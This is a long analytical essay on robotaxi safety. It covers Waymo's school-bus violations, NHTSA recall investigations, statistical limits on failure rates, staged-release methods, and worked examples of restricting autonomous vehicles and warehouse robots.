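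The explanation in the recall may have been incomplete. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not fit the recall's account of a car that waits and then decides it is in the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the number of incidents in Austin alone.

Waymo and the district also tested the cars together for four hours in a parking lot, using two cars from Waymo and seven buses of different makes from the district, according to an article in the files of the Oregon Legislature. Two or three more violations followed. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the test would have included 240 approaches. Even with no failures, that many approaches could show only that the failure rate was below one in 80.

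### A remote assistant answers "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

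Four human drivers passed the bus that morning while the Waymo car waited, and another followed it past. Education Week gives an estimate of 42 million such violations by American drivers each year. Comparing the car with average drivers would therefore set a low standard for this behaviour. A careful driver would have kept waiting.

The car's first decision was correct, and the human assistant made the mistake. A failure rate for this behaviour therefore has to include the assistants' errors. Suppose the software never misjudges a bus but requests help in one of every 20 encounters, and assistants wrongly tell the car to go in one of every 100 requests. The car then passes one loading bus in 2,000, twice the limit of one in 4,000 from the hypothetical safety case.

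The car was also already in a safe state when it sent the request. One remedy would be to let an assistant stop a car but not send it past a bus while the car's cameras still detect the bus's lights. More cars would then wait unnecessarily, which can cause other problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic signals to request confirmation. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that requests rose far above their usual volume and that replies took longer.

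### Most incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said it did so because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the fix. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed, but it can lead to a demand for another recall.

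Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the fix did not end the problem. We can't tell from this how much the fix helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose NHTSA knows of 60 incidents, 25 from the nine weeks before the fix and 35 from the year after it. If the 35 were spread over about 35 school weeks, the rate fell from about 2.8 per week to 1. If they all happened in the first 15 school weeks, it fell only to about 2.3 during those weeks. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

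Calculating the failure rate would also require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published the answer. In a separate investigation, NHTSA asked how often the cars had driven through school zones, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

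Waymo probably has the figures. Its recall report mentions an analysis of "increased rates" of passing school buses, and calculating a rate requires counting something besides the failures. The closest Waymo has come to publishing a count is its statement, reported by Education Week, that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week.

These figures allow only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Quartz quotes a letter from the Austin school district that put the average at 1.5 violations a week. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week and there were no failures outside Austin, the cars failed once in 2,000 encounters. But there were also failures in Atlanta, and others may have gone unrecorded because many buses elsewhere may have no cameras. Some of the encounters may also have been with buses that were not loading. Each of these would make the true rate higher. If "thousands"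 means 9,000, the rate would be lower.

School Transportation News compares violations per vehicle instead. It calculates that Austin had one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymo cars, a rate 65 times as high. But a robotaxi drives all day, while many private cars never meet a school bus. If each Waymo car met 65 times as many loading buses as the average private car, the two would have the same rate of violations per bus met. The real multiple is probably lower than 65, but nobody can say how much lower without a count of these encounters.

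Koopman adds that about 98% of Austin's ticketed drivers did not get a second ticket in the same semester. The comparison is fair for learning from a mistake, because the whole fleet runs the same software and in that sense is one driver, but it does not give a failure rate per bus.

### How many clean encounters would show that a fix worked

A developer could show that a fix worked by counting encounters after it, using the $3/p$ rule. If the old failure rate was one in 2,000 and the cars have 3,000 encounters a week, the required records are:

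| Claim about the rate after the fix | Encounters without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | 6,000 | 2 weeks |
| Below one in 4,000 | 12,000 | 4 weeks |
| At least ten times lower than before | 60,000 | 20 weeks |

The times are in school weeks and assume that reviewers notice every failure. A new software release every four weeks would restart the count before it could support the last claim.

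*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March, a claim that can be compared with this table. Excluding the summer holiday, that is about 20 school weeks. Waymo had been receiving about 1.5 citations a week in Austin, so 20 weeks without one there would support a reduction of at least 90%, if the number of encounters with school buses did not fall.

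This is the best evidence so far that the later changes helped, but it has two weaknesses. A citation requires a camera or a witness, so some failures could have gone uncited. The period also starts just after the last citation. That is reasonable if Waymo installed an important correction in March, but if the company simply counted back to the last failure, the run is long partly because of how the start date was chosen. A public list of software changes and their dates would help show which explanation is right.

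The absence of injuries is much weaker evidence. If the cars passed 25 loading buses in Austin without hurting anyone, the $3/p$ rule supports only the claim that fewer than about 12% of such failures cause an injury. The hypothetical safety case assumed that one in 1,000 does.

### Counting demands, finding failures and deciding when to act

Better crash statistics would not have revealed these failures, because there were no crashes to report. A report of one incident led people to the fault. Smart Cities Dive quotes the head of an association of state highway safety offices, who wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by a single viral video. That is good advice for judging total risk, but the crash data did not contain this fault.

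An operator therefore has to count demands as well as crashes. Koopman notes that Austin's schools have had an app for tracking their buses since 2016, so the location data for counting school buses there probably already exist.

Waymo's own monitoring found some of the failures, including one on 22 September that the company later identified as the first. But only the district's independent cameras showed the public how often the failures happened.

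Comparing two independent sources also gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 failures and the company's monitoring finds 15, with ten on both lists. The monitoring found half of the failures that the cameras recorded, so it probably found about half of all failures, which makes the total about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so both sources missed about five. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same failures, such as those in the dark.

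Finally, the operator should decide before release how many failures will trigger a restriction. Otherwise it will make that decision while it is losing money and has a promising fix almost ready. The invented fleet meets 4,000 loading buses in 18 school days. If its failure rate is exactly at the limit of one in 4,000, it will average one failure in that time. The table shows how often different rules would restrict the service within those 18 days:

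| Restrict the service at | If the rate is at the limit | If the rate is five times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures | 26% | 96% |
| 3 failures | 8% | 88% |
| 4 failures | 2% | 73% |

A lower threshold stops more of the dangerous fleets but also more of the acceptable ones. Three violations is a reasonable threshold for a behaviour that endangers children, because a false alarm would suspend service around schools for only a few hours each day. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, a fleet would have reached three in about two weeks. Waymo began correcting its cars more than six weeks after the first known failure. The school district asked Waymo to suspend service at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined.

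### What the American regulator can do

The monitoring duties in the new UN rules do not bind American companies, so NHTSA relies mainly on its power to investigate defects. It can require a company to hand over data, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

The recall system works better for faulty parts than for faulty behaviour. Ansley, who heads NHTSA's recall division, explains in a letter to Waymo that a manufacturer must send the agency eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones after a recall. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful for a cracked brake hose, because a new hose solves the problem. Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed the school bus recall, so every car had the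 remedy while the cars were still passing buses.

The same thing happened with roadworks. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software because of how the cars behaved around construction zones. It began installing an update on 16 June and started to resume freeway service nine days later, according to Waymo (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways. Two further recalls were reported on 30 November, each covering all 4,488 vehicles, one for closed lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the lane incidents.

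The US government's planned rules on autonomous driving, announced in July 2026, could require better data. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies also report their mileage by month and place, and by whether a human was supervising. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for every company, and much sooner. IIHS considers the present data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars, according to press reports. If the failure rate per bus stayed the same, a fleet that size would pass more than four times as many loading buses as the present fleet.

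Mileage alone would not have exposed the school bus failures, though. The rules would also have to require companies to report how often their cars encounter situations such as buses loading passengers, closed lanes and police signals, and how often they fail in each. In December 2025, NHTSA already asked Waymo how many school buses its cars had encountered, so a rule would mainly have to make such reports regular and public.

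## Whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system whose failure rate is unknown

Until companies report how often their cars meet school buses or police signals, regulators have to make decisions about those cars without knowing their failure rates. Postponing a decision could lead to deaths either way, because a car already in service keeps driving and a car not yet released leaves its trips to human drivers.

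### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves made the best-known argument for early release in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They compared a policy of allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

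| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long term in every modeled scenario, and in the near term in most. These results are not forecasts, because the model calculates deaths from assumptions the user supplies, including how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017).

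Most of the gain comes from later improvement beyond the first 10%. At 25 miles an hour, the hypothetical fleet of 2,000 cars drives about 180 million miles a year. At the American death rate of 2013, human drivers would kill about two people over that distance, so cars that were 10% safer would save one life every five years. The argument therefore depends on the cars becoming much safer and needing public roads to do so. RAND argues that they need public roads because the software learns from experience, which small test fleets with safety drivers gather slowly.

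Companies can also gather driving experience through simulation and supervised testing. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. If cars can learn most of what they need this way, postponing their release delays safer cars by fewer years. Experience on the road also does not guarantee improvement, since Waymo's school bus failures followed a software release that came after its first 100 million miles.

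Autonomous cars also have to be safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and someone has to know that they are. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for determining this. Earlier calculations by Kalra and Paddock imply that detecting a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 50 billion miles, or more than 270 years of driving by a fleet of 2,000 cars.

Even a correctly measured 10% safety improvement could be misleading, because of what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose that, over some distance, older cars injure 100 people, while new cars with automatic emergency braking injure 80 when people drive them and 90 when a computer does. The computer-driven cars are 10% safer than the older cars and pass the threshold, but they injure ten more people than the same new cars driven by people.

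Kalra does not recommend release at the 10% threshold in all circumstances. A public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and Kalra thinks the right answer is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and states that this had no influence on the report.)

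The case for expansion is much stronger once a fleet has a good record. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early and give it to everyone. In January 2026, Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that no one yet knew whether they were safer. The IIHS comparison published that July largely settled the question for injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, but not for deaths or for other companies' cars.

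### Who has to prove what

When nobody knows whether a car is safe enough, the decision about releasing it depends on who has to produce the evidence. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, prepared for a US House of Representatives hearing, Koopman (2023) argues that the industry should prove it will deliver on safety before regulators give it favourable treatment. Because companies are under pressure to reach the next milestone and funding round, he expects the public to get the least that the industry thinks it can deliver unless the law explicitly requires safety. In a presentation in San Francisco three months later, Koopman (2023) listed as overstated the claim that future safety gains justify taking chances now, and recommended a "do no harm" deployment strategy.

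There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the data, can pay for more tests and profits from the release. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) applies this idea by giving regulators questions to ask a company about its claim to be ready for public roads.

But a regulator can also set the burden of proof so high that no developer could meet it. If a company had to show a lower death rate than human drivers before carrying its first passenger, no driverless car would ever enter service, however safe it was. In his testimony, Koopman asks for steps a company can take, such as following the industry's own safety standards, publishing crash data and accepting the same duty of care as a human driver.

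Lack of consent is a separate objection to release, and better evidence of average safety does not remove it. If a company releases an immature car so that it can learn, people on the road today take extra risk for the benefit of people who will use the road later. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, partly because the later benefit may never arrive. Schneier quotes an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as autonomous vehicle testing has had. The comparison is stronger on consent, because patients agree to take part in a trial and an independent board can stop it. It is weaker as an argument that any death should stop testing, because drug trials continue after deaths if the patients on the drug do no worse than the others.

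A city cannot ask every cyclist to consent to autonomous vehicles, just as it does not ask them to consent to newly licensed teenage drivers. The nearest practical equivalent to individual consent is a decision by a public body that answers to the people at risk. In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed robotaxi pilots that would have needed local approval, but she withdrew the plan in February, according to Vital City. Even with local approval, a majority could accept a risk that falls mostly on a few people, such as children who take the school bus.

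Koopman and Widen used their school bus example to argue that a good average safety record does not excuse a known dangerous behaviour. American regulators already tend to act on specific behaviours. Axios reports that Morrison, of the road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi companies about cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", said such scenes were not rare edge cases, and gave the companies until the end of the month to explain how they would fix the problem.

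### How far the next stage may go

RAND compared releasing cars widely with waiting, but a developer can also start with a few machines and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. A small fleet limits the harm if the decision to release was a mistake. It is difficult to decide how much larger each stage may be. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) provides a calculation for this.

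The assessor states only a probability $P$ that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Conservative Bayesian inference then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the system has completed some amount of operation without a mishap, and the next stage will be $k$ times as long. If $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would have come through the past operation cleanly, the chance of a mishap in the next stage is at most

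$$\max_{0<x<1}\ \frac{(1-P)\,x\,(1-x^k)}{P+(1-P)\,x}$$

A fault that causes frequent mishaps would probably have caused one already, and one that causes them very rarely will probably cause none in the next stage either. The chance of a mishap in the next stage is highest for a fault between these extremes. With $P = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, the worst case is a fault that had a 62% chance of causing no mishap so far, and the chance of a mishap in the next stage is then just under 5%.

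For a 95% chance of completing the next stage without a mishap, Bishop and colleagues give these limits:

| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Longest next stage, as a multiple of clean operation so far |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

Suppose a factory starts with ten driverless carts, and its assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence. Three months without a mishap make 30 cart-months, so the next stage may last 90 cart-months:

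| Three-month stage | Clean cart-months so far | Cart-months allowed | Carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 | Decided separately | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Third | 120 | 360 | 120 |
| Fourth | 480 | 1,440 | 480 |

The fleet can grow to 480 carts after nine months without a mishap. If the 90% figure is right, the chance of a design fault ever causing a mishap is at most 10%. But if the evidence justified only 50%, the chance of a mishap in the second stage alone could reach 30%. An assessor who used the 50% figure would allow only six more cart-months, or 18 days with the same ten carts.

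A clean record also covers less calendar time when a fleet is growing. If a factory adds carts at a constant rate, their total operation grows with the square of time. A next stage with three times as much operation as the past then quadruples the total but only doubles the elapsed time, so a clean year supports one more year, not three. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run cleanly for two years and the factor is five, so the record would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the record covers only ten months.

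Staged release depends on a clean record. One mishap proves that the system has a fault and removes all the confidence gained from that record. The software, the task and the surroundings must also stay the same, unless the developer can show that a change made nothing worse. Bishop and colleagues think the method best suits simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines and factories.

For cars on public roads, they would use it only in the early period, because nobody can be confident that such a complex system has no dangerous fault. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million km, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each stage. This again gives a factor of three, so the developer can run one car for a month, then three, then nine. If each car drives 10,000 km a month, the total is 130,000 km, and completing it without an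 accident justifies another 390,000 km. By the $3/p$ rule, the same record shows only that accidents happen less than once in 43,000 km. The record is therefore enough to justify the next, larger test, but far from enough for general sale.

### Whether a risk can be limited without a rate

Robots that keep learning after release make this harder, because a clean record describes how the robot behaved before it learned something new. In October 2026, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argued that developers of such robots cannot rule out behaviour that conflicts with human values and should aim to make the remaining risk acceptable. They set three conditions for this:

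- The risk is limited, which depends on its likelihood and severity, but also on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be reversed.
- The risk is justified, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or compensation.
- People can revise the judgement later. Playground equipment that was once safe, for example, now burns children in hotter summers.

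They also propose a form of staged release. Developers document what they do not know about the robot, and a group of experts decides whether it suits a particular setting. The robot then works in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where several people can supervise it, before it is allowed in homes. Its learning there sets the boundaries for what it may learn later. If the developer cannot credibly limit the risk, the robot stays out of service.

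These conditions are sensible, but van Lier and colleagues give no figures for them. Their statement that "a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable" would, taken literally, ground every airliner, because regulators accept aircraft on the basis that catastrophic failures are extremely rare. A more workable rule would be that an unsupported claim of low probability does not make such a harm acceptable.

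Whether a developer can show that a risk is limited without knowing the failure rate depends on the machine. As in the earlier calculation of acceptable failure rates, $H = Npq$: injuries a year equal demands, times the chance of failure, times the chance that a failure injures someone. If nothing is known about $p$, the only safe value is 1, which gives

$$H \le Nq$$

This limit is useful if $q$ is tiny. A robot that is too light, slow and weak to cause more than a bruise could fail every time without seriously injuring anyone. The developer still needs evidence that the speed and force limits work, but can test them separately from the learned policy.

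The hypothetical safety case for the car near school buses assumed that one failure in 1,000 seriously injures a child, and allowed one such injury in 100 years. With $p$ set to 1, the whole fleet may meet only ten loading buses a year, so in practice the cars must stay away from them. A machine that often meets people and can kill them therefore cannot satisfy the first condition without an upper bound on its failure rate.

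### A procedure for deciding

The same formula can organise the whole decision:

1. Describe the behaviour, the worst harm it could credibly cause and who would suffer it.
2. Check whether the machine can reach a safe state using only parts that engineers have verified. If it can, the rate that matters is how often those parts fail.
3. Count the demands per year.
4. Take the upper bound on the failure rate from tests of the current version. If there is no evidence, use 1.
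5. Multiply by the chance that a failure injures someone, and compare the result with the tolerable number of injuries.
6. If the result is too high, work out what it would cost to restrict the hours, places or speed. Include the harm done by whatever replaces the machine. Choose the cheapest restriction that is sufficient.
7. If no restriction is sufficient, keep the machine out of service or withdraw it.
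8. Decide beforehand how many failures will tighten the restrictions and how much clean operation will relax them.

American regulators are familiar with most of these factors. According to Koopman and Widen, the test for unreasonable risk is based on how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, how many people are exposed, and whether a better design is feasible.

### A slow warehouse robot

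Suppose a warehouse operator wants to use 50 robots to carry boxes. A learned policy steers them, and a conventional laser scanner stops them when someone is too close. The worst credible harm is that a robot pins a worker against a rack and breaks a bone. Standing still is safe unless the robot has already pinned someone, in which case it has to be light enough to push away.

The 50 robots each meet people 100 times a day on 250 days a year, for a total of 1.25 million meetings a year. Nobody knows how often the policy fails to give way. Engineers have tested the scanner in 30,000 varied meetings without a failure, so it fails less than once in 10,000. A robot can hit someone only when the scanner fails, so there would be at most 125 collisions a year even if the policy never gave way. This limit holds whether or not the policy and the scanner fail independently, provided the tests resemble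 real meetings.

Suppose force measurements suggest that one collision in 20 causes a serious injury at 1.5 metres per second, and one in 1,000 at 0.3. The robots would then seriously injure up to six people a year at the higher speed, and up to one person in eight years at the lower. If the company and its workers will tolerate one serious injury in five years, the robots may run at 0.3 metres per second where people walk. They can go faster in aisles closed to people, so the restriction slows deliveries slightly without stopping them.

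The company should still begin with ten robots. If it has grounds for 90% confidence that the scanner system has no dangerous design fault, it could run all 50 for nearly eight weeks after three months without a failure, and for another seven months if there were still no failures. A scanner failure would end the expansion even if nobody was hurt.

### A driverless car near schools

The worst credible harm is the death of a child. The car has a safe state, which is to wait behind the bus, so the danger is that it does not stop or moves off too early. In the hypothetical safety case, the 2,000 cars meet 40,000 loading buses a year, and track tests support a failure rate below one in 133. The fleet could therefore drive past up to 300 loading buses a year and seriously injure 0.3 children a year, or three in ten years. The cars need a restriction because the tolerable rate is one serious injury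 in 100 years.

The RAND argument matters here, because a restriction can also cause injuries. Suppose human drivers seriously injure someone once in ten million miles and these cars once in 50 million. If passengers make the cancelled trips in human-driven cars, the restrictions compare as follows:

| Restriction | Serious injuries to children prevented a year, at most | Serious injuries added a year |
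|---|---|---|
| Halve the fleet | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Suspend the whole service for two hours each school day | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Route cars around loading buses, avoiding 97% of meetings | 0.29 | Less than 0.001 |

The last row assumes a detour of one mile for each bus avoided. Avoiding buses removes nearly all the risk to children and has almost no downside, so the operator has no good reason to refuse. Suspending the whole service would probably do more harm than good if the assumptions are right. But if one failure in 100 seriously injured a child, the unrestricted fleet could injure three children a year, and a full suspension would be better than no restriction. Waymo's failures in Austin hurt nobody, but there were too few of them to rule out that rate.

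Halving the fleet looks like the worst choice only because this example assumes that the cars are safer overall than human drivers. California's motor vehicle department had no such assurance in August 2023 when it ordered the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The robotaxi revolution is here* (2023). A robotaxi carrying a passenger had collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. Halving the fleet reduces the number of encounters with fire engines but doesn't make each encounter any safer.

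An operator can route cars away from school buses because buses follow timetables, but it cannot plan routes around emergency scenes because a fire can start on any street at any hour. If the cars fail at such scenes too often and the operator cannot fix the behaviour, it has to bring back safety drivers or take the cars off the road.

An authority may also have to withdraw a fleet because it can no longer trust the operator's data. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged the victim about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators a video of the first collision but did not mention the dragging. If a company leaves out its worst failures, the authority cannot use its clean record to put an upper bound on the failure rate and has to set $p$ back to 1.
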